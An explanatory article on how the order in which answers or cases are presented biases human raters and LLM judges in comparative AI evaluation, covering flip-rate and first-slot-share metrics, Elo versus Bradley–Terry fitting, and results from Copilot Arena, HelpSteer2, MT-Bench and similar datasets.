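# Presentation order effects in comparative AI evaluation

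## Where does order enter an AI comparison, and how is its effect measured?

In a comparative evaluation of AI systems, a person or a model looks at two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one. Developers use these comparisons to rank chatbots, choose among drafts and produce training data. An order effect is a change in the pick caused by the order in which the answers or cases appeared, rather than their content.

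Comparison is appealing partly because it is easy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training from preferences, explains that people and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the winner only has to beat the answer next to it, so both may be wrong.

### One pair of answers, from prompt to score

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jacket. Two chatbots, X and Y, each write an answer. A web page puts X's answer on the left and Y's on the right, and the person reads both and clicks the left one. An answer's slot is the place it occupies, whether left or right on a screen, top or bottom in a list, or first or second in a block of text. The click is a verdict for X over Y, but it is also a choice of the left slot, and we can't tell from a single click whether the answer or the slot mattered.

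The reader can also be an LLM judge, a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that receives the question and both answers in one prompt and returns a verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compare this pairwise format with single-answer grading, where the judge scores one answer at a time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Split and Merge* that single-answer grading avoids position bias, a judge's tendency to favor one slot whatever answer it holds. But according to Zheng and colleagues, single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Evaluators therefore still compare pairs, even though position bias can affect the verdict.

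The verdict on the wine stain now has two possible uses, and one is to help rank models on a leaderboard. The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, a website first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. Only votes on anonymous models count toward the official ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

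The other use of these judgments is in training, where the preferred answer becomes the "chosen" one and its rival the "rejected" one. Some interfaces collect finer judgments (an early one at Anthropic had an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other), but Lambert notes that developers still reduce them to a binary signal before training. If the record keeps only "chosen" and "rejected", it no longer shows that X was on the left. The same vote can also serve both purposes, since LMArena shares a percentage of its data with model providers to help them improve their models.

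Either way, somebody has to turn a pile of verdicts into numbers, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor i a single score s_i and derives the probability of a win from the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the stronger side a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable.

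Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo in 1929 and its formal statement to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Their survey also shows that the competitors differ between the two uses. On a leaderboard, the competitors are chatbots, and each gets one score. In training, they are individual answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to compute the score from the prompt and the answer, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

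This formula has no term for an answer's position. If the person clicked on the left answer partly because it was on the left, that influence can only show up in the fitted scores. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's text, lists the annotator's interface and the framing of the comparison, along with helpfulness and honesty, among the things that a reward model compresses into one number.

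### Slots, case sequences and match order

"Order" can mean several different things in this process, and they call for different remedies, so it pays to keep them apart.

Each answer in a comparison occupies an earlier or later slot. Survey researchers have decades of evidence that the order of questions and response options can change people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reviews that work for AI and adds that questions about opinions are more sensitive to these effects than questions about facts. A preference between two chatbot answers is mostly an opinion. Position bias toward the earlier slot is called primacy, and bias toward the later slot is called recency. Both terms come from psychology. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) recounts Asch's (1946) finding that the adjectives people read first in a description of a person weighed most in their impression. Glanzer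 and Cunitz (1966) is a standard reference for recency effects.

Raters also judge many cases in a row, and earlier cases can influence how they judge later ones. This is a sequence effect, and it can occur even when items are scored one at a time rather than in pairs. During work on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which people scored single texts for subjectivity, one annotator noticed that texts following several highly subjective ones tended to get lower scores than they otherwise might have. This is one person's report about their own scoring, so it illustrates the effect but cannot establish its size.

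Tiredness can look similar. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4 to 1.5 at the start to 1.7 to 1.9 in the last batches, although the trend was weak for one annotator. Longer runs might mean that people had stopped deliberating, or that similar texts happened to sit together, which is one reason to shuffle the cases. Earlier cases can influence an LLM judge that works through twenty cases in a single conversation, but not one that gets a fresh prompt for every pair.

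The last kind of order arises after all the judging is over. Some leaderboards have used the Elo system from chess, which updates two ratings after each match:

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A), with E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, E_A is A's expected score given the current ratings, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose two models both start at 1400, with K = 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1416 and B drops to 1384. Because A is now the favorite, it loses about 17.5 points when B wins the second match, and it finishes at roughly 1398.5 against B's 1401.5. If the order of the matches is reversed, A finishes about 3 points ahead, so the model that wins last ranks higher even though each model has one win in both cases.

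Giving recent games more weight makes some sense for chess players, because they improve and decline, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't change. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, gives that as its reason for using a Bradley–Terry fit, which takes in all the matches at once and would rate the two models in the example exactly level. How much the update order matters depends on how close the competitors are. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reshuffled the same 1,000 simulated results many times and found that ratings were stable when one model won 60% of its matches, but that ratings from any single ordering were unstable when it won close to half. The simulation included no judge bias, so match order can distort a ranking even when every verdict is unbiased. A Bradley–Terry fit removes that distortion, but it doesn't correct for the effect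 of an answer's position in the judge's prompt.

### Measuring the pull of a slot

The direct way to expose position bias is to show a judge the same pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a request to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. The first answer is just "5050", and the second writes out the formula that leads to 5050. In this example, the judge prefers the answer with the formula. After the swap, it again picks the answer in second position, so its winner changes to the bare number.

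The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the winner changes when the order is swapped. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the same answer wins in both orders. Without ties, the two add up to 100%. The first-slot share is the share of all individual verdicts that go to the answer shown first.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, giving 200 verdicts. It picks the same winner both times in 60 pairs, the first slot both times in 30, and the second slot both times in 10, so the flip rate is 40%. Each of the 60 consistent pairs contributes one first-slot verdict, because the winner was in front once and behind once. Each of the 30 contributes two, and the 10 contribute none. The first-slot share is therefore 120 out of 200, or 60%. If the 40 flips were instead split evenly between the slots, the flip rate would still be 40%, but the first-slot share would be 50%,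 the same as for a judge that never flips.

| Judge | Keeps its winner | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | First-slot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to the first slot | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40% | 60% |
| Flips evenly both ways | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin each time (expected) | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first slot | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

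In general the first-slot share is one half plus half the difference between the two kinds of flip. It registers the net lean and lets opposite flips cancel, so a balanced share can hide a great many of them. Its advantage is that it does not require a second showing. Where people vote only once on each pair, as on Arena, nobody can compute a flip rate, but the first-slot share is still available, provided that chance decided the order. (If the better answers tended to sit on the left, a high share would partly reflect quality.)

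Some studies report only the fraction of flips that went to the first slot, which is 75% for the first judge in the table. Shi and colleagues object that this penalizes consistent judges. A judge with two flips in a thousand pairs, both toward the first slot, would score 100%.

Published figures need careful reading because definitions vary and ties complicate them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports position bias as the distance between one half and the probability that the answer in slot A wins. For the judge GPT-5.4-mini, that distance is only 0.013, yet its verdict changes on 13.7% of pairs after a swap, which looks like the balanced case. But for another judge, Qwen 3 8B, the reported bias is 0.192 and the flip rate is 0.189. If every verdict picked a winner and both figures covered the same pairs, this would be impossible, because the share of first-slot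 wins can differ from one half by at most half the flip rate. The benchmark allowed ties, which might explain the discrepancy, since ties lower the probability that A wins even if the judge doesn't favor slot B. The paper's flip rate also counts a change from "A is better" to "tie", although the judge didn't pick the same slot twice.

The coin-tossing judge in the table has no preference for either slot, yet it flips on half of the pairs. Telling such noise from position bias requires repeating the same question in the same order. Shi and colleagues define repetition stability as the share of repeated trials that go to a judge's most frequent choice, averaged over all questions. Three trials that come out A, A, B give two thirds. Even random choices score high when there are few trials, averaging 0.75 with three trials and two options. A score of about 0.8 in that setup would therefore be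 poor, and a judge at that level would flip often even without position bias.

A judge can be highly stable and still be biased. One that always picks the answer in the first slot gives perfectly repeatable verdicts that depend entirely on order. Neither the flip rate nor a measure of repetition means much unless both are reported.

### When order becomes a hidden variable

Order is a hidden variable when it affects the verdicts but the people who collect or publish them have not recorded, reported or balanced it, and each of these omissions causes a different problem.

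Failing to balance the order of answers can change who wins. Norman and colleagues found that the standard loader for generative judges in RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, puts every chosen answer in slot A. A judge that always replies "A" therefore gets a perfect score. Raw agreement doesn't reveal the problem, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, drops to zero for every judge because the correct label never varies. When the team assigned the slots at random for each pair, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

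If X is randomly placed on the left in half of its comparisons with Y, position gives X no systematic advantage. But unless the positions are recorded, nobody can measure how much the raters favored one side, or whether they favored it more on hard questions. With recorded positions, an analyst can add a position term to the Bradley–Terry formula, as *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does for LLM judges. If the data consist only of comparisons between X and Y with X always on the left, however, the analyst can estimate only the sum of X's advantage and the left position's advantage.

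Measuring the effect of case order also requires a record of that order. CIFAR-10H, a set of image labels from 2,571 crowd workers, keeps each worker's 200 answers in the order of presentation, along with response times. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used this record to follow individual workers through a session and identify some whose accuracy changed considerably. A table of only images and labels would have shown the workers' overall accuracy of about 95%, but not these changes.

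Outsiders can rarely run that kind of check on preference data for chatbots. Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the process and writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

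## Do people favor a position when they compare AI answers?

Some people favor a position, and how strongly they do seems to depend on the interface. In the datasets that include win rates by position, the first answer's share of the decided votes ranges from 47% to 86%. The 86% figure comes from programmers choosing between two pieces of code during their own work.

### The Tab key in Copilot Arena

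Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot normally show one suggestion for the next few lines of a program in grey text, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visual Studio Code extension that shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to accept neither. An accepted suggestion is inserted into the programmer's file and counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. The extension collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users in three months.

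The extension randomized which model's completion appeared on top. It also held back the faster completion until the slower one was ready, so that speed couldn't favor either model. Users still accepted the top completion 86% of the time.

A first-slot share of 86% is a very large lean. The formula for that share implies that pairs where the top answer wins in both orders outnumber pairs where the bottom answer wins in both orders by 72 percentage points, so at most 28% of pairs could keep the same winner after a swap. Randomization stopped the lean from favoring any particular model, but it didn't make the votes more informative.

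The calculation assumes that users would have voted on the same pairs in either order, which is doubtful. The platform served more than 4.5 million suggestions, so fewer than one display in a hundred ended in a vote. A user who disliked the top completion may often have kept typing without looking at the bottom one, leaving no vote. The 86% therefore describes the completions people accepted, a small and unusual part of what they saw.

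The most obvious explanation for the top slot winning so often is the keystroke. Tab is easier to press than Shift+Tab, and people already use it to accept a single suggestion. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot and described an "acceleration mode", in which people know what they want to write next and accept short, expected suggestions almost at once. If users brought that habit to Copilot Arena, many would have pressed Tab before reading the alternative.

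Chi and colleagues checked the decision times. Users who chose the top completion took a median of 6 seconds, and users who chose the bottom one took 9. The team concluded that choosing the top was not automatic. This is reasonable for the typical choice, since a reflex doesn't take six seconds. But half of the top choices were faster than the median, and a sizable minority could have been reflexive. Even users who took six seconds may not have compared the completions, since they could have read the top one, decided it was good enough, and pressed Tab without reading the other.

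Satisficing is survey researchers' term for settling for the first acceptable option. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list randomized presentation order as the way to detect it.

Another analysis from Copilot Arena fits this explanation. The team measured the character-level similarity of the two completions and plotted it against decision time. Users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were more alike, as one would expect of people looking for small differences. Decision time showed no such trend when users chose the top completion, so many of them probably hadn't compared it closely with the other.

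None of this evidence separates the effect of screen position from the effect of the key. The top completion comes first in reading order, appears where a single suggestion normally would, and takes one less keystroke to select. Decision times can't separate the two effects, but an experiment that gave Tab to the bottom completion for half of the users could.

### Small leans toward the second answer

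People paid to compare chatbot answers work under quite different conditions, and their verdicts show a much smaller imbalance in the opposite direction. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for training reward models. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, scored each response for helpfulness and several other qualities, and then chose one of six grades of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not declare a tie.

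Three to five people judged most pairs, and the team averaged the three most similar judgments. The average favored Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. In the remaining tasks, the average was zero.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The response that annotators read later may have made a stronger impression, which would be a recency effect. Alternatively, stronger models may have written a larger share of the second responses, in which case the annotators may have been right to favor them.

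Response 2 also did better on the separate helpfulness scores, scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. This doesn't necessarily support the stronger-model explanation. Although annotators scored the responses one at a time, they could see both, so the order could have influenced the scores as well as the preferences.

The strength of the preferences doesn't show whether annotators favored a position either. They called Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, a difference of 3.7 points that makes up most of the total 5.1-point gap. A weak bias toward the second position would tip close calls, particularly when annotators can't declare a tie, but so would a small difference in quality. Bias could therefore account for all of the gap or none of it, and if the stronger models tended to appear first, the bias would be larger than the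 gap. Comparing how the same model fared in each position would help considerably in separating bias from quality.

*SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, reports a similar gap. Its annotators compared short role-playing replies against detailed criteria and had to justify every preference. They chose option B in 43.63% of votes and option A in 39.23%, which the paper calls a mild position effect. If the models were randomly assigned to A and B, having to give reasons did not entirely remove the preference for B.

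### Even splits

The largest of these datasets shows no measurable imbalance. It comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government where users see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes that had a winner, and model A won 49.94% of them. With so many votes, chance would usually move the figure by no more than about a quarter of a point, so even a net lean of half a point should have been visible. The split was also close to even in every mode of the arena, including the one where users pick the two models themselves (50.1% for model A).

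What we can infer about French voters from the even split depends on how the dataset was balanced. Zilinskas and colleagues describe the split as consistent with the release's "balanced construction". If the platform randomly assigned answers to sides before users saw them, the result is good evidence against a net preference for either side. But if someone balanced the A and B labels while assembling the release, the split would have been even however people voted.

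These figures become comparable once ties and undecided cases are set aside:

| Data | What people compared | First slot won | Second slot won | First-slot share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena, Chi and colleagues | Stacked code completions | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues | Chatbot answers in French | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| *SocialArena* | Short role-playing replies | 39.2% | 43.6% | 47.3% |
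| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Chatbot responses | 36.5% | 41.6% | 46.7% |

Copilot Arena clearly differs from the other three, and it is the only one in which people voted while getting something else done. Effort may explain the difference, but so may the keys, the layout and the type of answer, which also differ.

DSArena could have added a useful case. On this platform, users upload their own data and compare two complete analyses, with reports that average 13 pages, so a hasty vote would save them a lot of reading. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, collected 2,038 votes from 779 users, assigned the two analyses to positions A and B by chance, and added a position term δ to a Bradley–Terry regression:

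P(A wins) = σ(δ + η_A − η_B + the effects of features such as length and number of figures).

Here η_A and η_B are the strengths of the two models. Between equal models with equal features, a δ of about 1.8 would give position A an 86% chance of winning, as in Copilot Arena. Sun and colleagues controlled for position bias and published estimates for nine features of the analyses, but they didn't publish a value for δ, so readers can't tell whether there was any position bias.

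### What individual voters do

An even split between left and right votes wouldn't show that individual voters are unbiased, even if the answers were placed at random. Suppose that of 100 voters, 30 always click on the left answer, 30 always click on the right one, and 40 choose by content. The total will be close to even, although 60% of the votes carry no information about the answers. One person's biases can also cancel out, as they do for a judge that favors each position equally often, or change over a session.

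Conversely, a strong overall preference for one position can hide unbiased votes. In Copilot Arena, 86% of votes went to the top slot. Every user may have leaned heavily toward it, but the same figure would result if 72% of the votes came from people who always press Tab to accept the top completion and the other 28% from people who ignore position. An analyst who could identify the second group's votes would want to keep them, because they would be free of position bias.

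If the order is random, a record of who cast each vote is enough to look for people who favor a position. A voter with no lean should pick the left answer about half the time. Only about two in a thousand such voters would, by chance, split 40 votes 30 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction. This check doesn't require anyone to see a pair twice, but it does require people to vote often. Copilot Arena logged a user ID and the answers' positions with every vote, but its average user voted only seven times, and DSArena's fewer than three. The Compar:IA release has no user identifiers.

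*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a swap test in which human annotators compare 15 pairs of answers for each instruction, plus the same 15 pairs in reverse order. Each annotator's bias score is the number of biased pairs divided by 15. Fifteen pairs give only a rough measure of one person's bias. Someone who is swayed on 20% of pairs in the long run would average three biased pairs out of 15, but could easily show one or five.

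*PARIKSHA* used a swap test of this kind and reported one of the more reassuring results about people. It flipped the two options in a random 10% of its pairs and put those pairs back into the pool. Human verdicts were more than 90% consistent on average, and people showed no particular preference for either option overall.

How good 90% is depends on how often people contradict themselves when the display hasn't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated side-by-side comparisons of the same responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

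Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbots. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Oddly, people were more consistent after a swap in one study than without a swap in another. The tasks differed, and perhaps their difficulty did too. The responses in the memory study differed in how an assistant used what it remembered about a user, and preferences about that are largely a matter of taste. To separate the effect of position from noise in people's judgments, the same people would need to rate the same pairs repeatedly in both orders. Ordinary preference data can't supply this because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the widely used datasets rarely contain a second rating of the same output by the same person.

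### When one side comes after the other

All of these comparisons let people look back and forth between two answers, but in a debate, one side speaks before the other. Some researchers have proposed supervising AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment that balanced the speaking order so that the correct side spoke first about half the time.

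Judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. If they had to choose a side in every debate, the first speaker won about 61% of the time. The gap was wider in the 72 judgments of debates that the researchers had not deliberately biased, where judges were correct 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Those two figures are less precise because the sample is smaller, but a 43-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

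This is a primacy effect, but the recency explanation for HelpSteer2-Preference would need the opposite. Display order may not be the only cause, however. An opening speaker can set the terms of the argument, and the next speaker may have to spend time responding, so changing the order can change what each side says. Finished chatbot answers don't react to each other. To isolate the effect of sequential display, a study would have to show some people the answers side by side and others the same answers one after the other.

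### People and LLM judges

Researchers sometimes use human verdicts as an unbiased benchmark for measuring an LLM judge's position bias, and one recent comparison appears to justify this. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined three collections of human preferences into 27,734 pairs and had three LLM judges decide the same pairs. Humans chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while GPT-5.1 chose it in 53.1% of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.2%.

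The human half of this comparison provides no evidence about whether people favor a position. The people had voted long before, on other platforms, and Wedgwood and colleagues then randomly assigned the two responses in each pair to slots A and B. Even if everyone had always chosen the left answer, about half of their choices would have ended up in slot B. Testing people for position bias would require knowing where each response appeared when they voted. The figures for the LLM judges don't have this problem, because the judges received the responses in the newly assigned order. With this many pairs, even a lean of two or three points is far too large to be due to chance.

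Psychology experiments provide better evidence of a difference, although they didn't involve comparing AI answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran experiments on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019, and reanalyzed the original human data alongside the new results.

One task described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants estimated the chance that each was the doctor, learned that one of them had performed surgery, and estimated again. Either before or after these questions, they also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. In a later study with a pilot and a flight attendant, the order of the questions shifted the two models' estimates but not people's. In a preliminary study about other professions, the models' ratings of a third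 person's judgment also depended on whether the man or the woman came first, but people's ratings did not.

Order also affected people in the hospital task. Vitali and Banaji measured the effect on a scale where 0 means that order makes no difference and 1 means that every estimate given in one order exceeds every estimate given in the other. People scored 0.33, GPT-4o 0.54 and Claude 0.74.

Part of the gap between people and models may come from the measure, which uses only the ranks of the estimates and ignores how far apart they are. All 210 of Claude's final estimates were exactly 100% when the question about surgery came first, and the median was 95% when it came last. This five-point shift produced a very large effect because Claude's answers hardly varied. The same shift would have produced a much smaller effect among the more scattered human answers.

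People were less sensitive to order than these two models, both now old, but order still affected people. The effect also concerns the order of questions in a conversation, which is quite different from the left and right positions of answers in an arena. *PARIKSHA* offers a closer comparison for AI answers, because people and an LLM evaluator both judged duplicated pairs with the options flipped. Both were more than 90% consistent on average.

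## How strongly do LLM judges favor a position, and why?

LLM judges tested in 2026 change their verdict on roughly one in ten ordinary pairs of chatbot answers when the order of the answers is swapped. When the two answers barely differ, many judges change their verdict almost half the time. The position they favor varies from judge to judge, and the same judge can favor different positions on different tasks.

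Position bias looked worse in early measurements. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human verdicts that researchers use to check LLM judges. All the judges they tested showed strong position bias, and most favored the first answer. The study covered only a handful of models from 2023, and later judges don't follow the same pattern.

### Flip rates in 2026

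The broadest recent test comes from Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They published flip rates for 17 of the judges on two benchmarks. MT-Bench supplies 2,391 comparisons, and its labels record which answer people preferred. JudgeBench supplies 350 harder items in areas such as mathematics and coding, and its labels record which answer is correct. This table shows some of the results:

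| Judge | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Average of all 17 | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

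Older judges seem to have done much worse. Shi and colleagues collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges, most released in 2023 and 2024. On MT-Bench questions, these judges changed their verdict in 18% to 43% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

Some of that difference comes from how the judges were tested rather than from progress. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 20% of pairs in the first study and 7.7% in the second. Shi and colleagues compared every candidate with the same fairly weak chatbot, made the judge name a winner, and used a setting that adds randomness to its output. Norman and colleagues used other pairs, allowed ties, and set the randomness to zero. A flip rate depends on the pairs and the prompt as well as the judge, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

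### Why repeating the prompt can't reveal the bias

The table's second column shows how well a judge agrees with itself when given the identical prompt several times, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Norman and colleagues predicted that at least one judge would score above 0.95 on this measure and still have a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did, and they were also the two most repeatable judges in the study.

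A small model of the judge explains how this can happen. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, a statistical method for combining conflicting human and LLM verdicts, describe each verdict with two quantities. The first, θ, is how much better the judge finds answer A than answer B. The second, β, is the pull of the first slot, and it is negative if the judge favors the second. They combine into the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B:

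log-odds with A first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with A second = 2θ − 2β

Suppose one judge rates A clearly better (θ = 1) and has no position bias, while another rates A only slightly better (θ = 0.5) and favors the first slot (β = 0.5). With A first, the log-odds are 2 for both, so both pick A 88% of the time. Repeating that prompt would give a more precise estimate of θ + β but wouldn't distinguish the two judges. After a swap, the unbiased judge still picks A 88% of the time, while the biased one drops to 50%. Subtracting the log-odds after the swap from the log-odds before it cancels θ and leaves 4β, so a swap can isolate position bias.

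Repetition is even less informative when the judge runs without randomness, as all 21 did here. A model that always outputs its most probable next word will nearly always repeat its verdict, whatever produced it, so a high score mostly reflects the zero-randomness setting.

Ties may have distorted the reported bias of both judges, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact size of that bias. Qwen's verdict flips on 18.9% of pairs when the order changes. Its repeated verdicts almost always agree, so randomness can explain only a few of those flips, and the change of order must explain most of the rest.

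Shi and colleagues give a cleaner example, from a test that left the model's randomness on and allowed no ties. In repeated trials on MT-Bench questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave essentially the same verdict every time, but it picked the same winner in only 67% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped.

### Close answers flip most often

The same two equations show why flip rates depend on the pairs being judged. If a judge always gives its more probable verdict, it flips exactly when the quality difference it perceives, θ, is smaller in magnitude than its position bias, β. Its flip rate is therefore the share of pairs with |θ| < |β|, so the same judge will flip more often on a collection of near-ties.

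A judge with some randomness behaves similarly. With a mild lean of β = 0.2, it flips on about 10% of pairs when one answer is much better (θ = 1.5) and about 52% when the answers are equally good. Guessing alone would produce nearly as many flips on equally good answers, so the lean shows up mainly in the first-slot share, which is 60% for those pairs.

Shi and colleagues found that judges were most consistent about candidates that won or lost nearly all their comparisons against a fixed opponent, and least consistent about evenly matched ones. They measured the quality gap between a candidate and the opponent by how far the candidate's overall win rate was from 50%.

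This result is partly built into the measure, because a pair that flips counts as half a win. A candidate can only reach a 90% win rate over 100 pairs if at most 20 of them flip, so candidates with very high or very low win rates have to look consistent. The middle of the range is more informative, because candidates with win rates near 50% had the most flips even though a candidate could reach 50% without any.

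The pattern also appears when the judges are compared with each other. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict. Swapping the answers changed the most verdicts on the pairs where the judges disagreed. The length of the answers had little to do with how often verdicts changed.

How close two answers seem depends partly on the judge. Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed best with the correct labels, flipped less often on JudgeBench. A plausible reason is that a judge that finds the mistake in a proof sees a wide gap between the two answers, while one that misses it finds both proofs equally convincing and may choose by position.

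### A benchmark of near-identical stories

Lech Mazur's benchmark (@LechMazur, 2026) asks each judge to compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story, then compare them again in the opposite order. In April 2026, the median model changed its choice when the order was reversed in 45% of the cases where it committed to a winner. GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort, had the highest rate at 66%. For example, it picked whichever version of a story about a midnight bakery was shown first.

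These rates are much higher than those on MT-Bench because the stories give the judge almost no basis for choosing between them. With θ near zero, either noise or a weak pull toward one slot can decide the verdict. A flip rate of 45% is slightly below what coin tossing would produce, so it doesn't by itself prove that the median model favors a slot.

Two other figures do suggest a real preference for the story shown first. Averaged over the models, that story won 63% of the time, and GPT-5.4's 66% is higher than guessing can explain, if there were enough cases. Many models also gave the first story a better score, by an average of 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 7, although Mistral Large 3 tended to score the second story better.

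The judges didn't have to pick a winner, and some often declined. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it picked a winner in only 55% of cases. When two stories are nearly the same, declining to choose is arguably the better answer. ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely flipped and still picked a winner in a solid share of cases, so a judge can be fairly consistent without abstaining often.

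GPT-5.4's two-thirds reversal rate on Mazur's benchmark doesn't apply to everything it judges. Norman and colleagues measured 11.4% for the same model on MT-Bench, with its reasoning switched off. Mazur also had reason to expect GPT-5.4 to do badly, since he has said he built the benchmark out of annoyance at the model's repeated reversals in everyday comparisons. The benchmark is best read as a stress test of what a judge does when the content doesn't settle the matter, as is common when developers compare two drafts from one model or two versions of the same system.

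### Judges lean in different directions

Shi and colleagues scored each judge's lean on a scale from −1, where every pair flips toward the first slot, to +1, where every pair flips toward the second. They did this for MT-Bench questions and for DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks. Six of the 15 judges show the range:

| Judge | MT-Bench | DevBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | +0.18 | +0.75 |
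| Gemini 1.0 Pro | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | −0.12 | −0.12 |

On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 judges leaned toward the second answer, some only slightly. Zheng and colleagues had found that judges mostly favored the first answer on questions from the same benchmark, so the questions can't be the cause of that preference.

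The two columns also differ for most judges. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo change direction, but their leans are so small that "no clear lean" would describe them nearly as well. The changes in the size of the lean are more convincing. Claude 3 Haiku went from a modest lean to an extreme one, and it picked the same winner in both orders on only 23% of the software pairs. The difference in material may not be the only cause, since judges could declare a tie on DevBench but not on MT-Bench.

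The contrast is even sharper for Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model from the same family. Zhang and colleagues had three judges compare summaries of the same text in both orders, and estimated β at about −2.35 for Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These estimates imply that, when the judges named a winner between two equally good summaries, Haiku would choose the second over the first by about 110 to 1, GPT-4o-mini by about 3 to 1 and DeepSeek by about 5 to 4.

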